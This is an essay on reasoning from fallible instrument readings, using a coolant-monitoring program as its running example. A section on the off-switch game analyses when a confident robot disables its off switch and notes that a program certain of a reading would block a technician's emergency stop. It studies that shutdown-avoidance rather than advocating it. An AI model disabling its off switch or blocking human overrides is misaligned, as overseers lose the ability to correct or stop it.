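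A coolant sensor that worked better in hot coolant than in cool could have excellent average reliability, but many of its malfunctions would occur in cool coolant, where they could cause false alarms. So a good account of the mechanism should cover the conditions in which the sensor works as well as how often it works.

### Doubts about one's own reasoning

A reasoner may also have to judge its own conclusions. Philosophers use the term higher-order evidence for evidence about how well someone has evaluated their other evidence. Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* describes a cargo pilot flying from London to Philadelphia whose employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles instead. Her credence that she does is initially 0.5. She studies her dials and gauges, which she knows strongly support one answer or the other, and becomes confident that she has enough.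 Ground control then warns her that she has been suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without noticeable symptoms. Pilots in this state do no better than chance at evaluating such evidence. She is in fact healthy and reasoned well, but she has every reason to believe the warning.

Many philosophers think that her credence should go back to about 0.5. David Christensen defended this kind of answer in 2010. He holds that such a warning calls for a change of belief because it indicates that the earlier belief was irrational. He has also stressed that even an ideal reasoner can receive misleading evidence of having reasoned badly.

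Others, including Thomas Kelly, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Titelbaum, have argued against this verdict. The pilot's credences before take-off give them some support. She would have agreed then that the amount of fuel a set of dials indicates doesn't depend on the oxygen supply to her brain, so her credence in having enough fuel, given those dials, was high with or without hypoxia. If she conditionalizes, she should ignore the warning and keep her correct conclusion. This plan also has the highest expected accuracy according to her earlier credences.

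But an impaired pilot can't reliably carry out that plan. Suppose 100 pilots are hypoxic, and half of them misread the evidence while feeling just as sure as the rest. If they all stick to their conclusions with a credence of 0.95, their average Brier error is 0.45, compared with 0.25 if they all return to 0.5. Schoenfield has elsewhere distinguished the update procedure that is best to follow from the one that is best to plan to follow, which helps to explain why both sides seem partly right. Believing whatever the dials support would be best for pilots who could do it, but it is a poor plan for pilots who can't tell whether they are doing it.

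### Treating reasoning as an instrument

Returning to 0.5 makes sense if the pilot treats her own reasoning as an instrument and her conclusion as its reading. An instrument that does no better than chance has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its reading leaves the old credence unchanged. By ordinary conditionalization, someone who was 80% confident that a wall was red, saw it as red, and then learned that their colour vision was no better than chance should go back to 80%.

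Schoenfield argues that this approach breaks down if the pilot is uncertain about what it is rational to believe. For the warning to return her to 0.5, she must have started with a credence of 0.5 that the dials support "enough fuel". But someone that unsure about what the dials support should also have a credence of 0.5 in "enough fuel" when she reads them. On this account, the dials support an answer only together with the pilot's judgment about them. Yet she judged that they support an answer by themselves, so she would have to treat her reasoning as an instrument for detecting a relation that she has good reason to think isn't there.

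Schoenfield's tentative solution is to give the pilot two kinds of credence. Her instantaneous credence is what she would answer within a few seconds, and her reflective credence is what she would answer after thinking it through. Before she studies the dials, her instantaneous credence is 0.5 because she doesn't know what she will conclude. She normally defers to her reflective opinion as she would to an expert's, so her instantaneous credence rises once she has worked out an answer. After the warning she stops deferring, and her instantaneous credence returns to 0.5. She is now uncertain about what her own thinking produces rather than about rationality, so the contradiction disappears. Schoenfield offers this as a sketch of how people respond to such warnings and doesn't claim that it describes an ideal reasoner.

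The sketch suits a computer program well, because a program does not have the result of a calculation until it runs it. Suppose the coolant machine's control program has a credence of 0.1 that the pump has failed. It runs a diagnostic calculation that is normally right 99 times in 100 and gets the result "pump failed". If the program records this result as a reading, with a status variable for the calculation, its credence rises to 0.92, then returns to 0.1 if it receives a report of memory faults that would have made the result random.

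The program still has to use its processor to discount the faulty result, and the memory faults could affect that calculation too. Some philosophers object that treating reasoning as an instrument leads to a regress, because interpreting each result would need another instrument. Schoenfield replies that complex reasoning can be treated as an instrument without treating every inference as one. Barnett also thinks that checking has to stop somewhere. He suggests that people may trust their own perception, memory and reasoning without first having evidence that these are reliable, but need such evidence before trusting gauges or other people.

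It is hard to say which parts of a program would count as its own faculties in this sense. A lookup table, a diagnostic routine and a second model that it consults may all run on the same machine. An engineer can avoid the question by testing each part from outside, on problems with known answers. If the engineer reruns the pump calculation on a machine that is working properly, with the same accuracy, and again gets "pump failed", a credence of 0.92 is then justified. The original result may have been correct too, but the program couldn't use its correctness as a reason to keep it.

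## Believing a reading without being certain of it

Someone who sees "normal" on the coolant sensor usually just believes that the coolant is fine, without forming a credence of 0.99999995 and using it in everything they do next. Philosophers call this attitude outright belief. A program does much the same when it uses "the coolant is fine" as a premise in later calculations without attaching a probability to it.

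If the program stores that premise with a probability of 1, conditionalization can never lower that probability. Drawing on the philosopher Henry Kyburg, Delgrande contrasts two more careful approaches. A reasoner can hold a claim only to some degree, or it can adopt the claim outright but be prepared to give it up. Adopting claims outright makes later reasoning much simpler, but philosophers disagree about what justifies it and how a reasoner could tell when to give one up.

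### Belief from a reliable process

According to Goldman's reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, and on a simple version of the view it is knowledge if it is also true. The believer doesn't have to be certain or have evidence that the process is reliable. This explains how people can know the time from a clock without having studied clocks. Beddor considers the theory's reply to scepticism one of its main advantages, because beliefs about the world can be justified even if the believer can't rule out an elaborate deception.

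A "normal" reading from the coolant sensor easily meets this standard, but whether an alarm does depends on the version of reliabilism. Process reliabilists ask whether the belief came from a reliable process. "Believe whatever the sensor reads" is right 99.95% of the time, so a belief based on an alarm passes. Indicator reliabilists ask whether the belief, or the ground for it, reliably indicates the truth. An alarm doesn't, since five out of six alarms are false. The indicator version gives the better answer here, although a process reliabilist could reach the same answer by treating "believe the alarms" as a separate process.

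Reliabilists also have to decide in which situations a belief must tend to be true. Beddor mentions situations close to the actual one, or normal conditions for using one's faculties. If an engineer counted conditions as normal for the sensor only when it wasn't malfunctioning, every alarm in those conditions would be correct, and belief in overheating would be justified after all. The relevant situations therefore need to include malfunctions at their usual rate.

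Beddor compares two people, Gwen and Ben, who have the same basic beliefs about the world. A demon systematically deceives Ben, so only Gwen's beliefs are reliable. Two control programs could differ in the same way if both received a long run of "normal" readings, one from a working sensor and the other from a sensor stuck on "normal". A reliabilist would say that only the first program's beliefs are justified. An inspector who can examine both sensors can use this verdict, but neither program can determine whether its own beliefs are the justified ones, so neither can use the verdict to decide what to store. Beddor also points out that reliabilists usually say nothing about credences, so their theory permits belief without certainty but doesn't specify how much risk of error remains.

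### Dretske's condition

Fred Dretske set a much higher standard in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, where he defined knowledge as belief caused by information. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, explains, a signal carries the information that a claim is true only if:

P(claim | signal and what the receiver already knows) = 1

A signal carries the information that something is true only if the probability of it is exactly 1 given the signal and below 1 without it. A fuel gauge, for example, carries the information that there is some fuel left only if its reading raises the probability of this to exactly 1.

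Dretske gives three reasons for not accepting a probability below 1. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that a tank is full and the information that it is warm, each with a probability of 0.91, but not the information that it is both. Any threshold below 1 would also be arbitrary. Finally, someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red before looking, so it seems wrong to say that they already have that information.

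His remaining reason is that a lower requirement would break what he calls the xerox principle, that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Suppose that information required a probability of only 0.99, and that a series of devices copied the coolant sensor's reading, each making a mistake 1 time in 1,000. If mistakes never cancelled out, the tenth copy would match the original with a probability just above 0.99, and the eleventh with a probability just below it. The eleventh copy would then not carry the information in the original reading, even though each copy carried the information in the one before it.

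Suppes, in *Probability and information*, replies that people expect information to decay as it passes from one source to another and allow for this. He doesn't see the argument about combined claims as a problem either, because a conclusion that depends on many pieces of evidence is often more doubtful than any of them alone. He also objects that real instruments don't meet Dretske's condition. A Geiger counter misses some particles and registers others that aren't there, but it would be absurd to conclude that it conveys no information. Suppes seems right about chains, since a program can calculate how errors build up from one copy to the next without needing a point where the information suddenly disappears.

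Dretske anticipated the worry that no signal ever meets his condition. When engineers call a meter accurate, they assume that its spring won't break and that the resistance of its wires won't change. Dretske calls such stable background facts channel conditions, and treats their probability of failing as 0. Without a fixed background, he argues, nobody could say what any signal conveys, just as no room would ever be empty if dust and molecules counted as things. He admits that the choice of which facts count as stable enough is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic.

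That defence works well for bizarre failures that nobody has reason to consider, but the coolant sensor's malfunctions have a known rate. If the engineer treats the sensor's working properly as a channel condition, a genuine alarm carries the information that the coolant is overheating. If malfunctions remain a relevant possibility, even a "normal" reading carries no information about the coolant, because there is still a 5 in 100 million chance that it is overheating. Either way, the theory treats the two outputs alike, although a "normal" reading is almost certainly right and an alarm is probably wrong.

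Knowing that malfunctions are rare isn't enough to decide which treatment is correct. In one of Dretske's examples, someone sees Jimmy come through the door but can't rule out that it is his twin brother Johnny. As long as Johnny remains a relevant possibility, the observer doesn't know that it is Jimmy, even if Johnny rarely comes home so early.

The theory does explain why a lucky reading isn't knowledge. The Informational Turn's blog post *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information* describes a clock that stops at 6:30 pm. Someone who looks at it at 6:30 the next evening gets the right time but no information, because the clock would have shown 6:30 whatever the time was. A malfunctioning coolant sensor that happens to read "normal" while the coolant is cool is also right only by luck. The simple version of reliabilism counts the resulting belief as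 knowledge, since the belief is true and "normal" readings are generally reliable.

Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, identifies a further difficulty with a probability of 1. A signal that gives a claim this probability also gives it to everything the claim entails. If the coolant is overheating, the alarm isn't false, so an alarm that carries the information that the coolant is overheating also gives a probability of 1 to the claim that the alarm isn't false. The alarm should raise the probability of a false alarm from 0.0005 to 0.83, but on this account the probability drops to 0.

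Dretske wanted to avoid such results. He held that a person can know something without knowing what they recognize follows from it, and that no signal can rule out every imaginable deception. Jäger argues that Dretske's definition of information commits him to these results anyway.

A defender could reply that the alarm doesn't prove the sensor is sound, because the background assumptions already gave the sensor's soundness a probability of 1. That reply is consistent, but it assumes what the engineer needs to find out. The engineer would need an independent reason to treat the sensor as sound, and the known malfunction rate is a reason not to.

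### High credence and the lottery

On the Lockean view, named after John Locke, a reasoner believes a claim if its credence in the claim exceeds some threshold below 1, such as 0.99. With that threshold, a program would believe the coolant sensor's "normal" readings but not its alarms, which seems right. The program could also lose a belief if new evidence lowered its credence below the threshold.

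In Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, a fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999999 chance of losing, so a Lockean believes of each ticket that it will lose. If someone who believes several claims should also believe them all together, the Lockean must conclude that no ticket will win, while knowing that one will. Dretske avoids the paradox by denying that anybody knows in advance that a ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. A Lockean can instead deny that someone who believes each of several claims should always believe them all together.

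A program might believe every reading from a sensor because each has a 0.9995 chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the probability that 1,000 readings are all correct is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61. For 10,000 readings, it is about 0.007. The program would believe each of the 10,000 readings while being almost certain that at least one was wrong.

Nearly all the coolant sensor's errors are false alarms, which a Lockean program wouldn't believe. If it believed only the "normal" readings, the chance that 10,000 of them were all correct would be about 0.9995. At one reading a minute, its credence that they were all correct would take about 140 days to fall below 0.99. The paradox remains, but the program can do a lot of reasoning before it causes trouble.

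Delgrande offers a way to keep such beliefs consistent. His program assigns a probability to each possible world, which is a complete description of how things might be. It selects the most probable worlds until their total probability passes a threshold, and then counts as a belief whatever is true in all of them. If two claims are beliefs, so is their conjunction. If the program treats equally probable worlds alike, it will select all million outcomes of the lottery, so it won't count "this ticket will lose" as a belief for any ticket.

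The drawback of this consistency is that what the program believes about a reading depends on how many others it considers at the same time. With 10,000 readings, each with a 0.9995 chance of being right, and a threshold of 0.9, the program must include worlds with as many as eight errors before their total probability passes the threshold. It will therefore believe that no more than eight readings are wrong, but it won't believe that any particular reading is right. If it considered only one of those readings, it would believe that the reading is right.

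Because the program keeps the underlying probabilities, it can gain and lose beliefs. Suppose its threshold for belief is 0.99. After one coolant alarm, its credence in overheating is 0.17, so it does not yet believe in overheating. A second alarm, if its errors were independent, would raise the credence to 0.9975, enough for belief. If a hand thermometer with an error rate of 1 in 100 then read "normal", the credence would fall to 0.80 and the program would drop the belief.

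### Levi's full belief

Isaac Levi held that a reasoner may sometimes be certain of a fact. *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson, 2006) traces this view to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who argued that the mere logical possibility of error is no reason for genuine doubt. In Levi's sense, someone who fully believes a claim does not regard its falsehood as a serious possibility. Levi also held that people should apply the same standard to practical decisions as to theoretical questions, so they can't rely on a full belief in the laboratory and then doubt it when they have to act.

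Levi also held that people can have good reason to give up their full beliefs. An inquirer can be certain today that the coolant is fine and still recognize that she may change her mind tomorrow.

Levi's most interesting argument is against people who infer from past mistakes that their present beliefs probably contain mistakes too. They have to rely on their present beliefs to identify the past mistakes. Similarly, an engineer who estimates the coolant sensor's malfunction rate at 1 in 1,000 uses a record of readings and true values, and has to accept some of that record to calculate anything. Levi is right that nobody can doubt everything at once, but this doesn't show that the engineer should take the content of a particular reading for granted.

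According to Levi, a belief can be worth giving up even while an inquirer is certain that it is true. He holds that she should be concerned about introducing errors only in her next change of belief. Dropping a claim doesn't add a new one, so it can't introduce an error. It does lose information, but that may be worth it if it lets her consider a better theory. If her aim were instead to reach the complete truth eventually, giving up the belief could only look like a step backwards.

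Levi also allowed inquirers to acquire full beliefs by following a reliable routine, such as accepting what a trusted instrument shows. Fully believing the coolant sensor's "normal" readings looks sensible, because that routine would be wrong only about once in 20 million readings. Fully believing its alarms would be wrong five times out of six, so that routine wouldn't count as reliable. Levi's view and the Lockean view therefore agree about which readings to believe, but the Lockean program still has a credence that later evidence can lower.

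### What makes a program retreat

A program that follows routines can end up contradicting itself. Suppose it fully believes both the coolant sensor and the hand thermometer, and the sensor reads "normal" while the thermometer reads "overheating". The program is now certain of two claims that can't both be true, a state Peter Gärdenfors called "epistemic hell". Olsson explains that contradictory beliefs can't distinguish serious possibilities from the rest, so they are useless for making any decision, including how to remove the contradiction.

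In response to Olsson's criticism, Levi conceded in *Contracting From Epistemic Hell is Routine* (2003) that a reasoner can't deliberate its way out of a contradiction. It has to follow a routine it designed while its beliefs were still consistent. In *Avoiding Epistemic Hell*, Olsson wants reasoners to take precautions sooner. When deciding whether to adopt a belief, they should consider how probable and informative it is, and also whether it could permanently halt inquiry later.

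A program that assigns no probability to being wrong can still detect a contradiction by comparing the claims it has stored. But most evidence against a belief doesn't contradict it. If the program stores only "the thermometer reads 'overheating'", the coolant could still be cool and the thermometer faulty.

Neither way of storing the thermometer's reading works well. After a "normal" reading from the coolant sensor, three independent hand thermometers reading "overheating" should raise the credence in overheating only to about 0.05, and a fourth to about 0.83. A program that stores each thermometer's reading as fact will drop its conclusion that the coolant is normal after the first one, when the coolant is still almost certainly fine. If the program stores only what the thermometers read, it will keep that conclusion even after the fortieth.

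The program could instead suspend a belief when its readings would be too improbable if everything it fully believes were true. It can calculate this probability without assigning any probability to those beliefs being false. If the coolant is cool, the probability that three thermometers all read "overheating" is 1 in a million, and for four it is 1 in 100 million. If the program suspends its belief that the coolant is cool when this probability falls below 1 in 10 million, it will do so at about the right time.

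To choose that limit, however, the designer has to know that a "normal" reading is wrong about one time in 20 million. If it were wrong one time in 1,000, the program should reconsider much sooner. So Levi's approach can work for a program, but only if the designer has already considered the possibility of error that the program ignores. The program also needs the sensor and thermometer readings, because once it has suspended "the coolant is fine", it must go back to them and calculate a credence.

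### Accepting a reading for a limited purpose

A program can keep its credences but ignore them for particular tasks, which gives it much of the benefit of full belief. L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief, a disposition to feel that something is true, from acceptance, a policy of using it as a premise. A lawyer preparing a defence can accept that the client is innocent even without believing it. Michael Bratman argued in 1992 that what people reasonably accept can vary with the context. Someone planning building work might assume that costs will be at the top of the estimated range, but would not assume this when betting on the final bill.

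Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder proposed in 2014 that belief works partly this way. On their account, someone who believes a claim is automatically disposed to treat it as true in reasoning, but the disposition can be overridden in some circumstances, such as when a mistake would have very bad consequences. People need this disposition because they can't take every small risk into account whenever they think.

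Accepting readings can greatly reduce the number of cases a program has to consider. If the coolant sensors on ten separate machines have just read "normal", a program that allows for an error in each has to consider 1,024 combinations of right and wrong readings. If it accepts all ten, it considers only one combination and ignores a probability of about 5 in 10 million that at least one reading is wrong. But accepting a single alarm would mean ignoring a probability of 0.83 that the coolant is fine. The program might still accept "the coolant is overheating" while working out which parts would need inspection if that were true, as long as it didn't use that premise to order a new pump.

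Keeping such purposes separate is difficult. Julia Staffel argued in 2019 that people probably don't manage these changes by anything like conditionalization, because outright beliefs are supposed to spare them such complicated calculations. Simpler methods can leave their beliefs and credences inconsistent with each other. A control program could make this mistake if it treated "the coolant is fine" as true to plan the week's maintenance, inferred that the pump inspection could wait, and later used that conclusion to judge whether the pump was safe, even though the premise was justified only for planning.

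Programs can deal with this problem by keeping records that people rarely keep. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, which he described in 1979, stores each belief with the reasons for it. When a reason no longer holds, the system can find the beliefs that depended on it. The coolant program should record, for each claim it accepts, the reading the claim came from, the purpose for which the program accepted it, and any conclusions drawn from it.

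Suppose a technician reports that the coolant sensor was broken all morning. The program can withdraw "the coolant is fine" and reconsider the postponed inspection. If a vibration sensor on the pump independently supported the postponement, the program can keep the inspection postponed. If the program has stored only its conclusions, it can't identify which ones depended on the broken sensor, so it has to keep them all or start again.

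## When a reading may be acted on without a check

A control program might accept "the coolant is fine" without a check when planning the week's maintenance, but may still need to check it before doing something more dangerous. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on the time and resources it takes, how likely the reading is to be wrong, and how much harm a wrong reading would do.

### What a check is worth

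Suppose a perfect check of the coolant costs 1, in whatever unit the operator uses for money and trouble. A needless shutdown costs 100, and letting the machine run while the coolant overheats costs 100,000. Shutting down a machine that is overheating counts as 0, because nobody could have done better.

Write p for the credence in overheating. Without a check, keeping the machine running has an expected loss of p × 100,000, and shutting it down has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 100. (An expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities.) The program should choose whichever is smaller. With a perfect check it would always choose correctly and lose nothing, so the check averts exactly that smaller loss. The program should therefore check when:

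min[p × 100,000, (1 − p) × 100] > cost of the check + expected cost of the delay

After a "normal" reading, p is 5 in 100 million, so keeping the machine running has an expected loss of 0.005, which is too small to justify a check that costs 1. If a missed overheat would cost a billion, the expected loss would be 50, and the same reading from the same sensor would need a check. The check becomes worthwhile when a missed overheat would cost more than about 20 million.

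After an alarm, p is 0.17. The expected loss is now nearly 17,000 if the machine keeps running and 83 if it is shut down. A program that can't check the reading should therefore shut the machine down, even though the alarm is probably false. If the program can check, it should spend 1 to do so and avoid losing 83 on average.

For the 20 million readings considered earlier, checking all 11,998 alarms would cost about 12,000 and prevent 9,999 needless shutdowns, which would have cost nearly a million. Checking the "normal" readings too would cost nearly 20 million more and prevent one missed overheat, which would have cost 100,000. At one reading a minute, an alarm sounds about every 28 hours, so a technician who checked only the alarms would do less than one check a day.

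| What the program has to go on | Credence in overheating | Better action without a check | Expected loss of that action | Is a perfect check worth 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "normal" reading | 5 in 100 million | Keep running | 0.005 | No |
| No reading | 1 in 10,000 | Keep running | 10 | Yes |
| An alarm, then "normal" from a hand thermometer | 0.002 | Shut down | 99.8 | Yes |
| An alarm | 0.17 | Shut down | 83 | Yes |
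| Alarms from two sensors that share a tenth of their malfunctions | 0.67 | Shut down | 33 | Yes |
| Alarms from two independent sensors | 0.9975 | Shut down | 0.25 | No |

A check is worth most when the two actions are almost equally good. With these losses, they are almost equal at a credence of about 0.001, where a perfect check averts a loss of nearly 100. Uncertainty about the coolant is greatest at a credence of 0.5, but the check averts a loss of only 50 there because shutting down is clearly the better choice.

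A check also takes time, and the coolant may be overheating in the meantime. Suppose the delay does damage D if the overheating is real and none if it isn't. After an alarm, checking first is better than shutting down immediately only if 1 + 0.17 × D is less than 83, so D must be below about 494 (calculated from unrounded figures). If the delay would do more damage than that, the program should shut the machine down at once and let the technician check the coolant before restarting it. Waiting for the technician is a gamble of the kind described in *Probability*, which contrasts a gambler in a casino, who can decline to bet, with an agent in the real world, for whom even doing nothing involves risk.

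The rule applies to one reading at a time, so it undervalues a check that could uncover a lasting fault. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensor has jammed on "normal". This adds only 0.01 to the expected loss from the next reading. But over a month without a check, the sensor will give about 43,000 readings, about four of them while the coolant is overheating, and the expected loss will grow to about 430. A monthly test in heated coolant would be well worth doing if it cost 100.

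### Why certainty makes checks worthless

If the program records an alarm as a fact, p becomes 1 and a shutdown has an expected loss of (1 − 1) × 100 = 0. If it records a "normal" reading as a fact, p becomes 0 and keeping the machine running has an expected loss of 0 × 100,000 = 0. In both cases, the program calculates that a check would avert no loss. The result for a "normal" reading would be the same even if a missed overheat cost a billion, because the program would still multiply that cost by 0.

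Such a program would shut the machine down needlessly 9,999 times in those 20 million readings, at a cost of nearly a million, and each time it would calculate that shutting down was right. Its designer could add a rule that forces a check before any shutdown. The check would help only if the program could act on the result, but a program that conditionalizes can't lower a credence of 1.

Rounding can cause the same mistake. A program that stores its credences to four decimal places will turn 0.99999995 into 1.0000. This does no harm while a missed overheat costs 100,000, but if the cost rises to a billion, the program will skip a check worth 50. The precision it needs depends on the most expensive decision it will use the number for.

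### Stakes and knowledge

In the coolant example, raising the stakes changes what the program should do but not its credence. Some philosophers think that stakes also affect what a person knows. In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), Hawthorne and Stanley start from how people criticise each other's decisions. Hannah is late for a restaurant booking and follows a hunch down the wrong street. Sarah can naturally complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, because she didn't know the restaurant was there.

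Hawthorne and Stanley propose that when a choice depends on whether a claim is true, it is appropriate to treat the claim as a reason for acting if and only if one knows it. Suppose someone holds a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery with a $5,000 prize, and a stranger offers a cent for it. It would be absurd to sell on the grounds that the ticket will lose and a cent is better than nothing. Hawthorne and Stanley would say this reasoning is bad because the holder doesn't know the ticket will lose. A decision theorist would say it is bad because the ticket is worth 50 cents on average.

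A good decision can rest on a bad reason. If the stranger offered five dollars for a ticket worth two, the holder should sell, but not because the ticket will lose. Similarly, an engineer who shuts the machine down after an alarm because "the coolant is overheating" may be right to shut it down, but for a bad reason.

Hawthorne and Stanley hold that whatever a person knows has a probability of 1 for that person. One objection is that someone who knew the coolant was fine would then have to bet on it whatever the stakes. One of their replies is that a person can lose knowledge as the stakes rise. When a missed overheat costs 100,000, an engineer might know from a "normal" reading that the coolant is fine. When it costs a billion, the engineer no longer knows this, the probability drops below 1, and a check has value again.

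They admit that this reply doesn't cover extreme odds at low stakes, such as risking three dollars to win a millionth of a millionth of a penny. Their other reply distinguishes judging a single decision from judging a person's epistemic character. Someone who bets everything on what they know may be right to do so this time, but the same habit will eventually lead them to bet everything on something they only seem to know. This distinction applies well to control programs, because a designer has to choose one routine for all future readings, including the wrong ones.

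Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath also connect knowledge with action, holding that anything a person knows is warranted enough for that person to act on, whatever the action, according to the review of *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. So on this view, an engineer who ought to check the coolant before acting doesn't know that it is fine.

The usual reply is that the stakes affect only how much evidence a person needs before acting. Critics describe a surgeon who has examined her patient but looks at the records again before removing a kidney. It seems natural to say that she knows which kidney to remove and should check anyway. Schwarz objects more broadly that people often don't know which option will turn out best, and can only look for one with a reasonably high chance of success and relatively minor drawbacks. In one of his examples, Alexandre acts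 rationally although he doesn't know that Veronique will ever show up.

Hawthorne and Stanley respond to such cases by saying that a driver at a fork may not know that the restaurant is to the left, but may know that it is more likely to be there, and can act on that. This brings the two sides close in practice, since both allow decisions based on likelihoods.

A control program is simpler and safer if stakes affect only how it acts on a reading, not whether the reading counts as knowledge. The program may use one "normal" reading to plan maintenance, set the pump speed and decide whether a technician can safely open the cooling circuit. If knowledge depended on stakes, the reading would count as knowledge for some of these decisions and not for others at the same moment. Finding the stakes at which it stops counting as knowledge would also require the credence of 0.99999995, which the program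 was supposed to do without. The program might as well store that credence and, for each decision, weigh it against the consequences of an error.

### The off-switch game

A machine's certainty can also remove its reason to let a person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U, and it has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

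The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what U is. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the action being worth 10 to her and 0.1 to its costing her 50. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. If the human knows the value of the action and always chooses correctly, she will stop the robot in the bad case, so waiting is worth 9. The robot therefore gains 5 by waiting. In general, its gain over its next best option is:

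min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

This has the same form as the value of a perfect check on the coolant. In both cases the gain is the smaller of two expected losses, one from acting when acting is wrong and the other from holding back when acting is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

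Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth 10. Waiting for a perfect human is also worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. If it thinks she makes the wrong choice 1 time in 20, waiting is worth only 9.5, and the robot expects to do better by disabling the switch. This holds even if its estimate is wrong and the action is really worth -50 to her. The uncertain robot should still wait for the same fallible human, since waiting is worth 8.3 to it and acting is worth 4. It should stop waiting only if she is wrong more than about 36% of the time.

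Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people rarely make serious mistakes but often get trivial choices wrong. They assume that the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then:

σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability of an override)

The slope measures how sharply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choices depend closely on what is good for her. The second is what the robot would lose on average if the overrides were random. When the second term is larger, the robot should ignore the human. This is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

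In the game, the robot is uncertain about what the human wants, while the coolant program is uncertain about a physical fact. Both kinds of uncertainty can have the same effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew exactly what the human wanted might lack some fact that she has, and so choose an action she knows would be disastrous. Suppose the coolant program has recorded "normal" as a certainty and a technician who smells burning reaches for the emergency stop. The program assigns zero probability to the technician being right and some probability to a needless shutdown, so by its own calculation it should block the stop if it can.

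In the model, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, while an underconfident one asks so often that it is of little use. Too much uncertainty also loses more value when the robot has more actions to choose from.

All this depends on strong assumptions. One is that the human is the robot's only source of information about U, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The gain from waiting also shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes more certain, so a robot that learns about people by watching them will gradually lose its reason to defer. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, though it isn't a problem if what the robot has learned is correct.

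However, what the robot has learned could be badly wrong. Ryan Carey argued in 2017 that a programmer's mistake in the robot's model of human preferences can remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the model gives zero probability to what the human wants, the robot can be uncertain about which of the remaining possibilities is true and still have no incentive to stop. Carey suggested making shutdown depend on something much easier to verify than the correctness of an entire prior, such as one small module.

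Other work restates the game in economists' terms. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats it as a game of incomplete information, in which the action's value is random and only the human learns it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a fully rational human never disables its switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

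### How satellite navigation permits unchecked use

Pilots can't stop in mid-air to verify a satellite position, so aviation has a formal way to decide when they may rely on one. It is based on a property called integrity, which covers how far a position can be trusted and how promptly the system warns users when they shouldn't rely on it.

Three quantities determine whether a position is good enough to use. The alert limit is the largest error the current manoeuvre can tolerate. The permitted risk is the highest acceptable probability of a dangerous error without a timely warning. The protection level is a bound the receiver calculates for its own position error, so that the probability of a larger error without a timely warning stays within the permitted risk. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the crew may not use the position for that manoeuvre, even if the position is accurate.

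International civil aviation standards set stricter limits where the danger is greater. For an approach that guides an aircraft down to about 200 feet, the alert limit is typically 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically, the permitted risk is 2 in 10 million per approach, and a warning must arrive within about 6 seconds. For an aircraft cruising far from land, the horizontal limit is several kilometres and the warning can take minutes.

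With the satellite-based augmentation systems used for such approaches, the vertical protection level is 5.33 times the standard deviation of the vertical error. If errors follow a bell curve, about one in 10 million exceeds 5.33 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 5 metres, the protection level is about 27 metres and the approach can continue. If poor satellite geometry raises the standard deviation to 7 metres, the protection level is about 37 metres and the pilot has to use another procedure.

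Receivers can also detect a faulty satellite by checking whether the signals agree with each other. This takes at least five satellites, or six if the receiver is also to identify the faulty one and continue without it. In the classic calculation, one of the satellites in view develops a dangerous fault about once in 10,000 hours, and the test misses no more than 1 such fault in 1,000, so a fault goes undetected at most about once in 10 million hours. The low failure rate helps to meet the permitted risk but isn't enough without the test.

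These calculations determine whether a position may be used for a particular purpose, and the receiver updates the result as conditions change. They don't make the position certain, and they are only as good as the failure model behind them. A protection level based on satellite faults and atmospheric delays is a poor guide to the error from a counterfeit signal, which could shift a position by kilometres while the satellites appear to agree.

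An engineer could use a similar scheme for the coolant sensor. If a missed overheat is 100,000 times as bad as making a check, the program may act on a reading without a check when the chance of overheating is below 1 in 100,000. A "normal" reading usually leaves a chance of 5 in 100 million, well within that limit. If a leak raised the prior probability of overheating to 1 in 10, the same reading would leave a chance of about 5.6 in 100,000, and the program would have to check it before relying on it.

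### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both, flight control software called MCAS acted on a false angle-of-attack reading. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too large. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

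Indonesian investigators found that the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high after being miscalibrated during an earlier repair. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the two sensors differed by about 59 degrees soon after take-off. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the problem on both flights.

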